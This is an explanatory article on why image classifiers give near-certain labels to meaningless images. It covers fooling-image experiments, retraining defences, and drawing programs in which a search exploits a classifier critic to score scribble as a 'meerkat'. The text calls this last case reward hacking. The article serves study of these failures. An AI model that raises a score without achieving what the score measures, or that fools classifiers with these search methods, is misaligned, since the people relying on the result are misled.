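# Why image classifiers are confident about meaningless images, and what happens when they judge machine-made drawings

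## What a classifier's confidence measures and how it can steer a drawing

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "baseball". Since 2012 the best ones have been neural networks, which learn from labeled photographs. The network gives each label a confidence between 0 and 1. This number can be high for a meaningless picture, although most people read it as a measure of how clearly the picture shows the thing named. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented abstract patterns and static that a good classifier labeled as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. This is a problem for some drawing programs, which use a classifier's confidence as their guide, because the drawing with the highest score can be scribble.

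### From pixels to a probability

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. A convolutional network, the design behind most of the early results, transforms that grid in stages. Akten and Grierson (2016), in *Collaborative creativity with Monte-Carlo Tree Search and Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe a small one that reads handwritten digits. Its first stage slides 32 filters across the image, each five pixels by five. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by learned weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The network sets negative sums to zero, then keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and height and makes exact position matter less. A second stage applies 64 filters to the first stage's output in the same way, so it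 responds to combinations of patterns over a wider area. A layer of 1,024 units combines these responses, and the last layer turns the result into ten numbers, one for each digit.

Those ten raw scores are the logits. Networks for photographs are much deeper and may end in 1,000 logits, but the final step is the same. A function called softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

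$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class *i* and $p_i$ its probability. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label for each photograph.

The sum in the denominator includes only the classes on the list. A network trained on digits has no "none of these" class, so it has to divide all of its probability among the ten digits even when the input is a photograph of a horse.

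A classifier can be nearly certain when one logit leads the others by a modest amount. If 999 of 1,000 classes have equal logits and the remaining class leads them by *d*, its probability is $e^d/(e^d+999)$. A lead of 6.9 gives 50%, 11.5 gives 99%, and about 16.1 gives 99.99%. Confidence is 99.99% whether the winning logit is 20.1 and the others are 4, or it is −83.9 and the others are −100, because adding a constant to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Confidence therefore compares the classes with one another and does not measure how much the image resembles any of them.

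Training doesn't set the overall level of the scores either, because the usual training losses depend only on differences between scores. In *ZeroPoint*, Marín (2026) describes how this affects text systems that choose from a short list of options. The scores of four bad options may differ from those of four good ones only by a constant, and an option slightly less bad than the others can get most of the probability. In one example, a request about an alarm came with three irrelevant options, and softmax gave each of them about a third. Marín's remedy was to add an explicit empty answer with a fixed score of zero, but most of the benefit came from training on examples in which no option fitted.

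In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tried rejecting images when every class probability fell below a threshold. This helped somewhat with unfamiliar photographs but did not solve the problem of images built to mislead. They also point out that an image can raise the probability of "baseball" either by having more of what the network associates with baseballs or by having less of what it associates with other classes, which shrinks the denominator in the probability calculation.

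### The probability of a label and the probability of an image

A classifier estimates *p(y|x)*, the probability of label *y* given image *x*. The probability of the image itself, *p(x)*, is a separate quantity. A model that estimates only *p(y|x)* is called discriminative, while one that models the images themselves is called generative.

A classifier's confidence can be high and correctly calculated even when the image is meaningless. Suppose a patch of static is almost impossible as a photograph of anything, but ten billion times more likely as a photograph of a lion than as one of any other class. If 1,000 classes are equally common, the correct value of *p*(lion|*x*) is above 99.9999%, even though the static is not a picture of a lion. A reader who also knew *p(x)*, the probability of the image itself, would discount the label. Nguyen and colleagues suggested for this reason that generative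 models might be harder to fool.

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, noticed that an ordinary classifier's logits can also be used to estimate *p(x)*, how likely an image is overall. Softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, so they trained a network to use that level to estimate *p(x)*. It classified small CIFAR-10 photographs with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 95.8% for a standard network.

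Grathwohl and colleagues' comparisons also show that an estimate of *p(x)* does not reliably identify unfamiliar images. They tested how well various measures separate CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles from photographs of house numbers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The image probabilities from Glow, a purely generative model trained on CIFAR-10, scored 0.05 because Glow nearly always assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers. Their own estimate of *p(x)* scored 0.67. A standard classifier's confidence scored highest, at 0.93, so confidence can help identify unfamiliar photographs as long as nobody has selected them to score well.

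A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Calibration is an average over a set of images, usually photographs much like the training set, so a classifier that is calibrated on that set may not be calibrated on other images.

### What "better than human" meant

The claim that networks recognize images better than people do rests largely on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and on an annual contest that used 1,000 of its categories. The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label was not among the network's five best guesses.

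Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, measured people on the same terms. One annotator practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 more at roughly one a minute, choosing from a list with 13 sample photographs per category. That annotator's error was 5.1%, against 6.8% on the same images for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner. A second annotator, who practiced on only 100 images and labeled 258, got 12.0% wrong. Later papers quote a "human level" of about 5%, which is the first annotator's score alone.

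In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues reported a top-5 error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the first published result below the human error rate. They warned that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. ResNet won that year's contest with 3.57%, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the winning error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, the classification contest's final year.

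GoogLeNet and the first annotator made different kinds of mistakes. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions, such as those among more than 120 breeds of dog, and 24% to not knowing that a category was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds, but about 6% of its errors involved images such as sketches, paintings, plush toys and statues, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. These were only about six images, but they are directly relevant to using such a network to judge drawings.

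Later work found problems with this comparison. Top-5 scoring is generous. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, for example, so a network can get any turtle right by naming all five. Top-1 scoring, which allows one guess, can mark a correct answer wrong when a photograph contains several objects. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) relabeled some 40,000 images to accept every label that fits. Five of them then trained for the task and took the test, scoring between 91.9% and 97.3%, while the best network scored 95.5%. Some of the same researchers had earlier gathered a new set of photographs by closely following the original procedure. On that set, the networks lost 5 to 8 points, and none of the five people lost as much as one. These five don't represent people in general, but the difference in how far scores fell doesn't depend on how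 good they were to begin with.

By 2022, the best networks scored above 97% on these more forgiving labels. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed the remaining supposed mistakes and found that nearly half were correct, while around 40% were plainly wrong to a human.

Progress since then has been slow, partly because of errors in ImageNet's labels. *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0% top-1 accuracy using only ImageNet's own training images, and *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reached 89.3% by fitting a simple classifier to features learned from far larger collections. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 50,000 validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels wrong. Against their new labels, EVA-02, a network trained with ImageNet's labels, scored 91.4%, DINOv3 (released in 2025) scored 87.7%, and the general-purpose language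 model GPT-5.4 scored 77.6%. All ten models they tested did worse on toys, drawings and other stylized depictions. EVA-02 fell from 91.5% to 87.3% and another supervised network, EfficientNetV2, fell from 88.8% to 79.0%, though on only 410 images.

Volkov and colleagues also found that 3.8% of the images contain nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They left these out of the scoring because no answer could be right, though a softmax classifier still gives each of them a label.

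### Three ways for a picture to mislead

An **adversarial example** is a recognizable picture that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the classifier mislabels it. Bendale and Boult show a photograph of a hammerhead shark that still looks like a hammerhead after the change, but the classifier labels it "scuba diver".

A **fooling image** is one that a classifier labels confidently even though people can't recognize anything in it. Unlike an adversarial example, which is very close to a real photograph, a fooling image can be far from every real photograph.

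A classifier also labels ordinary, unaltered photographs of things that are not on its list. Bendale and Boult's classifier labeled a photograph of rocks "baseball" because that label scored highest among those available. Such photographs turn up by accident, whereas fooling images are normally the product of a search, but both are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning that they differ from the data the network learned from.

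### How a score steers a drawing

A program that draws by trial and error needs four parts. The first proposes marks, which may be pen strokes, shapes or single pixels. A renderer turns the marks into an image. A **critic**, which is any model whose score steers the process, rates the image. A search procedure uses the ratings to choose what to try next, and the cycle repeats.

Akten and Grierson used a classifier's confidence to steer a drawing program. Its pen moves forward or turns, leaving a line behind it, like the turtle in the Logo programming language. In one configuration it has two speeds and seven angles, which gives 14 possible moves at each step. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations, up to about 100 moves ahead, and renders each one as a bitmap together with everything drawn so far. The reward for a continuation is the probability the classifier assigns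 to the wanted class, such as "meerkat". Monte Carlo tree search runs more simulations from the opening moves that have led to high rewards, then chooses a move.

The classifier's output is the loop's only information about what a meerkat looks like. If a tangle of lines scores 99.99%, the program has met its objective, even though the person wanted a meerkat. This is usually called **reward hacking**, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The term does not imply intent, since a search procedure has no concept of a meerkat.

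A search runs into such errors where a test on tens of thousands of photographs does not, partly because the two cover different images. The test uses pictures that people took and labeled. The turtle chooses among 14 moves at each of 100 steps, which gives about 4 × 10¹¹⁴ possible sequences. Hardly any of them produce a drawing that resembles a photograph, so a network's accuracy on ImageNet doesn't measure how it scores the rest.

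A search is also far better than random sampling at finding rare images. If one image in a billion gets a falsely high score, 50,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it. A search builds on whichever images score a little higher, so it can reach such an image in a modest number of steps, provided the score rises along the way. When a neural network does the scoring, the search can be very direct, because calculus gives the direction in which to change every pixel at once to raise the score.

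Choosing the highest-scoring drawing also favors error. Any critic's score partly reflects what one wants and partly error. An accuracy figure averages the errors out, but the top score is likely to include a large error in the drawing's favor. If a million drawings are equally poor and the critic's errors follow a bell curve, the top score will be inflated by an error of nearly five standard deviations, because the scores differ only by error. Searching harder is likely to make error a larger share of the winning score, unless good drawings are also easy to reach.

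How easily a search finds meaningless images that a classifier labels with confidence depends on the shape of the classifier's regions. Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis was that a discriminative network divides the whole space of possible images among its classes, and that the region it assigns to "lion" may be vastly larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. If so, a search that starts from a blank page or from noise and stops at high confidence can enter the region almost anywhere, and nothing in particular directs it toward the part that contains the photographs.

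## Meaningless images classified with near certainty (2013–2015)

Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get recognizable pictures. They took a method that volunteers had used to breed drawings of faces, cars and butterflies, and had a classifier make the choices instead. This produced hundreds of images that the classifier classified with near certainty, but in which people see only stripes, blotches or static.

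### How people bred pictures on PicBreeder

The volunteers worked on Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008. A user looks at 15 images and selects the ones that appeal, and the program copies those with small random changes to make the next 15 (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). Users can publish images they like, and anyone else can breed from them. People usually tire of such programs after 10 to 20 rounds, but a picture that passes from one user to another can go through hundreds. By 2011 users had published more than 7,000 images.

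PicBreeder doesn't store an image as a grid of pixels. It stores a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network or **CPPN**, that works out each pixel's color from the pixel's position. The inputs are the horizontal coordinate *x*, the vertical coordinate *y* and the distance from the center. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and applies one of a few functions, such as a sine wave or the bell-shaped Gaussian. A CPPN with one node of each kind might compute a pixel's brightness as

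$$b(x,y)=\sin\left(w_1x+w_2e^{-y^2}\right)$$

The sine repeats as *x* increases, which produces vertical stripes. The Gaussian term makes the stripes bulge sideways around the middle of the image, and the bulge is symmetric because the term has the same value at equal distances above and below the center line. Changing the weight $w_1$ alters the spacing of every stripe. Breeding changes the weights and occasionally adds a node or a connection, so the pictures start simple and grow more intricate.

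CPPNs easily produce symmetry and repetition, but they don't produce meaningful pictures by themselves. When Secretan and colleagues generated images from CPPNs with random selection, the results had structure but didn't resemble anything familiar.

### Putting a classifier in the users' place

Nguyen and colleagues automated the choosing with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. For each class (ten for digits, 1,000 for ImageNet), it keeps the image that has so far received the classifier's highest confidence. At each step, it picks one of these images at random, alters it at random and runs the classifier on the result. The new image replaces the stored one for every class in which it receives higher confidence. A variation on the best "lizard" so far might become the best "remote control", so progress on one class can help with another. The researchers also tried evolving images for one class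 at a time, which did not change the results.

They ran the search with two encodings, or ways of storing an image so that the algorithm can alter it. The first stores every pixel value as an independent number, which takes 784 numbers for a digit and 196,608 for a color image of 256 by 256 pixels. With this encoding, the search starts from random static and gives each number a 10% chance of changing, a rate that halves every 1,000 generations. The second encoding is the CPPN, which the researchers thought might produce pictures that people recognize because it had done so before.

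The two classifiers were LeNet, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012. LeNet was trained on the 60,000 training images in MNIST and misclassified 0.94% of the test digits. The copy of AlexNet in the study had a top-1 error of 42.6%.

### The confidence scores

For every digit, the pixel search took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labeled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The CPPN search reached the same confidence in only a few generations. Its images had more strokes and bars but still did not look like digits.

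Because MNIST is a small dataset, the researchers also tested whether a network trained on more images would be harder to fool. They used AlexNet, which had been trained on 1.3 million photographs. The pixel search was less successful against it, reaching a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. For 45 classes, though, it still found images that AlexNet labeled with at least 99% confidence.

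The CPPN search did much better with a quarter of the generations. After 5,000, its median confidence was 88.11%, and many images reached 99.99%. Each score is an average over ten versions of the image (five crops and their mirror images), so a high score doesn't depend on a pattern being in exactly one place.

AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and 86.7% on the ones it labeled correctly. A typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a correctly labeled photograph. The comparison favors the evolved images, since each was the best of many attempts and the photographs were not selected for their scores.

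A third method, gradient ascent, calculated how to change every pixel at once to raise the network's confidence. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used it in 2013 to visualize what a network associates with each class, but did not report the network's confidence in the images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet photograph with a little noise added and followed the gradient until AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognizable and looked unlike those from either evolutionary search. Adding penalties on the pixel values made them somewhat clearer but slightly lowered AlexNet's confidence.

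A later replication suggests that the pixel search did poorly on AlexNet mainly because it stopped too soon. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both evolutionary searches on AlexNet and got median confidence scores close to the originals. They then ran the pixel search with about six times as many tries per class, and its median rose from 25.89% to 99.91%.

They also tested two newer classifiers. ResNet-50 is a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. They also tried a simpler search of their own, SPOOF. It starts from a black image and repeatedly sets one color value of a random pixel to a random level, keeping the change only if confidence in the target class rises. The table gives the median confidence over 1,000 classes.

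| Classifier | CPPN, 2,000 tries per class | CPPN, 50,000 tries | Pixels, 8,000 tries | Pixels, 50,000 tries | SPOOF, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (Nguyen and colleagues) | 88.11% | – | 21.59% | – | – |
| AlexNet (Gupta and colleagues) | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

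ResNet-50 was harder to fool than AlexNet with CPPNs, but ViT-B/16 was by far the easiest to fool with static, so more accurate classifiers have not always been harder to fool. SPOOF's images differ from a black square in between 1% and 4% of their pixels. AlexNet's mean confidence in them was 75.42%, well below the median, because its confidence was low for some classes.

### What the images contain

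A person who knows the label of a CPPN image can often see where the classifier's confidence comes from. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Among the digits, images labeled 1 tend to have vertical bars, and those labeled 2 tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the search has to produce only the features that distinguish a class from the others, not the rest of the object.

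Some of the images, including the "strawberry", "digital clock" and "monarch butterfly", resemble the real things, at least to someone who knows the label. The researchers entered a selection of the images in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted them and gave them an award.

Many of the images repeat a single element. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so it could have been a side effect of the encoding. To test this, the researchers removed some of the copies by hand and ran AlexNet again. Its confidence fell slightly for many of the images, so the extra copies had been raising it. The researchers took this as a sign that the network responds more to small and medium-sized features than to an object's overall structure. A network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should become less confident when an image has many pairs of ears. The result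 is consistent with that interpretation, but the test used only hand-edited fooling images, so it can't show how much AlexNet relies on overall structure in photographs.

Different runs found different patterns for the same class, so there are evidently many ways to get a high score for it. Within one run, related classes often shared a pattern. For example, one type of image scored well for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

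Dogs and cats were the hardest classes for the CPPN search. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. ImageNet has so many dog and cat photographs that AlexNet may have learned those animals more thoroughly, which would mean that more training data makes a network harder to fool. The breeds may also compete in the softmax. An image that fits two kinds of spaniel equally well cannot get more than 50% for either, however strongly it activates the network's dog features. If so, the low scores partly reflect how finely ImageNet divides up dogs. Lehman, Risi and Clune later had the same difficulty in *Creative Generation of 3D Objects with Deep Learning and Innovation Engines* and added broader goals to the search, such as a "dog" score that sums the confidences of all the breeds.

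### Whether one network's fooling images work on another

The images probably didn't merely exploit accidents of one network's weights, because a second network often gave them the same label. Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of the ImageNet network that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 CPPN images on each, and tested each set on the other network. On average, both networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. With 1,000 classes, chance agreement would be around 0.1%.

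Both networks were highly confident much less often, giving at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. When they agreed on a label, the network used to evolve the image was more confident 96.6% of the time. For digits, the networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, and both gave at least 99% confidence to 27.3%.

Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. So some of what the search finds is common to networks trained on the same photographs, but more of it is specific to one network.

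In an interview for NVIDIA's *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, the researchers described an informal test outside the laboratory. A colleague, Dileep George, pointed an object-recognition phone app at a laptop showing fooling images. The app mislabeled them too, despite the different angle, lighting and network. Nobody reported how many images he tried.

Averaging the confidences of several networks does not eliminate these images, even though most of them are specific to one network. The researchers ran the search with each image scored by its mean confidence across AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with a mean of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. A mean that high requires at least 70% from every network, so these images fooled all three.

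The overall median of 65.2% doesn't show that a typical image fooled GoogLeNet at all, because an image that got 100% from AlexNet and CaffeNet and 0% from GoogLeNet would average 66.7%. Averaging the three scores made the search harder, but CaffeNet is only a slight variation on AlexNet, and three networks with less in common might have made it harder still.

### Retraining with a class for fooling images

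To test an obvious remedy, Nguyen and colleagues added CPPN images that had fooled a network to the training set as an extra class. They then trained a new network on the enlarged set and ran the evolutionary search against that network.

On MNIST, adding fooling images to the training data did not stop new ones from fooling the retrained networks. The first round added 6,000 fooling images to the 60,000 digits, and each later round added 1,000 that had fooled the latest network. By the time the researchers had trained 15 networks, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The networks' median confidence in newly evolved images sometimes dipped, to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered each time and was 99.15% for the last. Each new network recognized the old fooling images well enough, but the search still found others that fooled it.

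On ImageNet, by contrast, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images in the 1,001st class cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class had to be about seven times the size of a normal one, because retraining with a class of ordinary size did not prevent fooling.

The researchers suspect that ImageNet gave the better result because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits. Photographs have textures, shading and clutter that CPPN images lack, while a digit is a few smooth strokes on a plain background.

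The researchers also ran the retrained network on 70 recognizable PicBreeder pictures that were not in its training set. It put 45 of them (64%) in the fooling class. The network had learned to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not they show anything. This is a serious drawback for a drawing program, because a critic trained this way would reject good drawings along with meaningless ones if both came from the same drawing tool.

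In the NVIDIA interview, the researchers said that none of their attempted fixes had worked, a harsher assessment than their ImageNet figures suggest. But their reported retraining used only CPPN images, so the tests don't show whether the retrained network would still have been fooled by static or by images made with gradient ascent.

Gupta and colleagues tried the fooling class again, and it helped much less. On AlexNet, the median for the CPPN search fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%. On ResNet-50 it rose from 51.62% to 60.05%, although the median for the longer pixel search fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. SPOOF still reached medians above 97% on all three classifiers when it had three times as many tries. But Gupta and colleagues retrained only the final layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues had trained the whole network. The weaker result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier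 one. It may only show that a new final layer can't do much with features learned from photographs alone.

### Why the search did not find recognizable pictures

The CPPN encoding can represent recognizable pictures, and PicBreeder's users had made some with it. When Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on a selection of images from the site, its first guess was often related to the name the breeder had given the image. The search could therefore, in principle, have produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognize.

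MAP-Elites had no rule for keeping such a picture, though. If the archive held a recognizable strawberry with a confidence of 80%, a red speckled texture that scored 99% would replace it, whereas the people on PicBreeder would have kept the strawberry.

A search can also fail to find a picture that its encoding can represent. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, chose six PicBreeder images and tried to evolve them again with the same encoding and the same algorithm for altering it. They selected candidates by how closely each matched the target, as measured by a formula, rather than having users choose. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images. No run reproduced the skull, which users had reached in 74 generations of 15 images. No run reproduced the butterfly either,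 and only one reproduced the eye.

Woolley and Stanley blame the use of a target. The skull evolved from images that look like a crescent, a donut and a dish. Users kept those images because they liked them as they were, but a search that rewards resemblance to a skull discards them.

This complicates the comparison with PicBreeder, because people were better judges than AlexNet and, as a group, also had no particular target. MAP-Elites partly reproduces this lack of a single target, since it had 1,000 classes to fill and could keep a crescent as its best "banana". More importantly, Woolley and Stanley's failed runs ended with poor scores, while Nguyen and colleagues' search ended with excellent ones. If that search had just got stuck, AlexNet's confidence would have been low. The difficulty of finding a strawberry can explain why none appeared, but not why AlexNet was 99% confident in the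 images that did.

Changing what the search can make and how it uses the classifier's confidence seems to help. Lehman and colleagues kept MAP-Elites, CPPNs and an ImageNet classifier but evolved three-dimensional objects. Their program rendered each object from six angles and multiplied the six confidences, so a total of 90% requires an average of about 98% per view. A pattern that gets high confidence from only one side therefore scores low. They report that the objects were often recognizable, and in a user study the classifier's confidence was linked to whether people could tell what an object was. Because they changed the encoding as well as the scoring, the improvement can't be credited to the six views alone.

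*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) repeated PicBreeder's procedure and changed only who chose the images, replacing people with vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. In each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro looked at 15 CPPN images at a time, selected parents for 20 generations and then published one result. A full run had 2,000 sessions, and nobody gave the model a target.

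Some of the pictures are recognizable, including foxes, cars and the tops of soda cans. But when the researchers gave the model a different personality for each session, drawn from a pool of 1,000 written descriptions, between 10% and 20% of the published images were fine-grained patterns that people could not interpret. Two smaller models from the Qwen family produced only such noise. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), Earle and colleagues' project page, compares these patterns to the fooling images of a decade earlier and remarks that textures can satisfy a model's preferences as easily as objects can.

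The patterns also made one of the measurements misleading. Earle and colleagues measured how varied the images were in meaning by having Gemini caption each one and calculating how widely the captions spread. The runs with 1,000 personalities scored 0.734, slightly above the human archive's 0.730, despite all the noise they contained. The patterns are only known to resemble fooling images. The researchers did not check whether Gemini interprets a given pattern the same way each time, but they suggest doing so as a next step.

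### The hypothesis of oversized class regions

Nguyen and colleagues' explanation is that the region a classifier assigns to a class extends far beyond the photographs of that class. Each possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Training places boundaries in that space so that lion photographs fall on one side and other photographs on the other. The position of a boundary matters a great deal where photographs lie close to it on both sides, but the training images don't determine how far the lion region should extend away from all the photographs. The region may go on indefinitely, and a point deep inside it, far from any boundary, can get very high confidence.

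On this view, fooling images and adversarial examples both result from the same boundaries. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that an invisible change to a photograph of a lion could make a network label it "library". Such a change moves the photograph a short distance, across a nearby boundary. A fooling image for "lion" lies inside the lion region but far from any photograph.

Several results fit this well. Independent runs found different patterns for the same class, so the confident area is not one small spot. Three different methods reached this area, and Gupta and colleagues later reached it starting from black, white and random images. The scores also stayed high after cropping and mirroring, which would be unlikely if each fooling image were an isolated point.

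These results don't measure how large the confident regions are. A good search can find very rare images by following steadily rising scores, so its success is better evidence that such a path exists than that the regions are large. The pixel results are evidence against the strongest version of the idea, that confident regions fill most of the space. If they did, ordinary static would have scored highly from the start, but the pixel search began with static and reached a median confidence of only 21.59% on AlexNet after 20,000 generations.

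The contents of the images suggest a somewhat different cause. An orange pattern on blue is far from any photograph of a starfish pixel by pixel, but it has the colors that help identify one. A network that relies on such features would be confident about these images whatever the size of its regions. The two explanations are compatible, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

Nguyen and colleagues also could not test whether generative models would be harder to fool than discriminative ones, because the generative models of the time could not handle images like ImageNet's. Glow, a generative model, has since assigned a higher *p(x)* to unfamiliar images of house numbers than to images like those it was trained on, which shows that generative models don't always assign a low *p(x)* to unfamiliar images.

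Clune told the magazine Nautilus that he doubted anyone really understood the cause. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had proposed a possible mechanism in the same month that the fooling paper appeared. They argued that networks are confident about inputs far from their training data because the networks behave almost linearly.

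## Drawing agents rewarded by a classifier or a trained critic (2016–2019)

Akten and Grierson wanted a program that sketches in real time while a person pushes the pen around. It was supposed to draw a different cat each time and work any lines the person caused into the cat. They used an image classifier as the critic, so any drawing was acceptable if the classifier gave the intended class a high probability. With a fixed target picture, the program would always have steered back to the same picture. The program drew a legible digit with a simple classifier, but scribble with a far more accurate one.

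### How the program chooses a move

In Akten and Grierson's example, the pen's speed is either 0 or 2 and it turns by up to 30 degrees either way, so half of its 14 moves only turn it on the spot. Before each move, the program builds a tree that starts from the current drawing and branches into possible next moves. It repeats four steps:

1. It follows the most promising branches until it reaches a drawing from which it has not yet tried every move, and adds one of the untried moves.
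2. From there it picks moves at random until it reaches the depth limit.
3. It has the classifier score the resulting drawing.
4. It credits that score to every move on the branch that led there.

A formula decides which branch is most promising. Each move gets the value

$$\frac{v}{n_c}+k\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n_t}{n_c}}$$

where $v$ is the total reward from simulations that began with that move, $n_c$ is the number of those simulations, and $n_t$ is the number of simulations from the same drawing over all moves. The first term is the move's average reward. The second is large for moves that the program has rarely tried, and *k* sets how much that counts.

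Suppose the program has run 200 simulations. It has tried going straight ahead 50 times, with an average reward of 0.40, and turning left five times, with an average of 0.20. If *k* is 1, the values are 0.86 for going straight and 1.66 for turning left, so the left turn gets the next simulation despite its lower average. The left turn's second term shrinks as the program simulates it more, and if its average stays low, the program goes back to simulating the straight move.

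The program stops simulating after a fixed time, such as a tenth of a second, and makes the move it has simulated most often. Akten (2021) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Deep Visual Instruments*, that it runs hundreds or even thousands of simulations per move. The system took two to five steps a second on a mid-range laptop.

### What the three classifiers produced

Akten and Grierson tried three classifiers. The simplest was multinomial logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each class and applies softmax. The second was their small convolutional network for digits, similar to LeNet. The third was Inception-v3, a much deeper network from Google.

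| Classifier | Training images | Performance on test images | Result as a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST digits | about 90% correct | a legible "3" |
| LeNet-style network | MNIST digits | 99.2% correct | scribble, though no example appears |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet photographs | 3.58% top-5 error | scribble |

The "3" got a confidence of 100%, and other target digits gave similar results. Inception-v3 gave one tangle of lines a 99.999% probability of being a meerkat and another a 97.8% probability of being a white wolf.

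The rest of Inception-v3's top five were related animals. "Meerkat" was followed by mongoose, hyena, Egyptian cat and cheetah. "White wolf" was followed by timber wolf, Arctic fox, Samoyed and West Highland white terrier, all pale and doglike. So the scribble raised the scores of related classes together, perhaps because it contains something like a fur texture that the network associates with the whole group.

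The lists are weaker evidence of this than they look, though. A network usually computes the scores of similar classes from similar combinations of features, so almost anything that raises the score for "meerkat" will also raise the score for "mongoose". For the meerkat image, the other 999 classes also received only 0.001% of the probability in total. Their order shows which logits were next highest, but not that the image scored as much like a mongoose.

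### Whether the classifier alone was at fault

Akten and Grierson blame the deep classifiers rather than the search, because the same search drew a digit when logistic regression supplied the reward. In his thesis, Akten also reports that more accurate classifiers were worse critics. He attributes this to their training, which teaches them to give the same label when an object is moved, resized, turned or obscured by noise. This helps them classify photographs, but it may also lead them to accept abstract shapes as objects.

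The score of 99.999% for a scribble was clearly the classifier's error, not the search's. But drawing a "3" doesn't show that the search could have drawn a meerkat with a better critic. A pen that never leaves the paper can draw a "3" as a single curve, but a meerkat needs separate marks for the eyes, ears and limbs. According to Akten's thesis, the pen could also move without leaving a trail, but the 14 moves in the example don't include this.

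The way the search scores moves may also have favored scribble. It scores a move by completing the drawing many times, largely at random, and averaging the critic's scores for the results. Dozens of stray segments would spoil a neat outline of a meerkat but not a tangle of lines, so a move toward a neat outline could get a low average score even from a perfect critic. This is an inference from the method, and the effect can't have been overwhelming, because the program did manage to draw the "3".

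The published pictures can't show how much network depth matters, because the legible drawing comes from a shallow model trained on digits and the scribbles come from a deep one trained on photographs. The number of classes and the difficulty of the subject also differ. A pen can closely imitate an MNIST digit but not a photograph of a meerkat, so every drawing that Inception-v3 scored was unlike its training images.

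Comparing logistic regression with the LeNet-style network would be much cleaner, because both learned from the same digits. Akten and Grierson say that deep networks in general led to noise, but they show no drawing made with LeNet, give no count of successes and failures, and had no one else judge the drawings. These gaps matter little for the two scribbles, which hardly anyone would take for animals, but they leave only a general remark as evidence for the LeNet result.

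They also don't report how Inception-v3 scored a competent line drawing of a meerkat. If the score was 40%, a better search would only have found scribble faster. If it matched the scribble's 99.999%, the program would have found scribble first because there are many more ways to scribble than to draw a meerkat well.

### Why logistic regression may have led to a legible digit

Logistic regression has one weight per pixel for each class, so the weights for "3" can be laid out as an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The logit for "3" is

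$$z_3=b_3+\sum_j W_{3j}\,x_j$$

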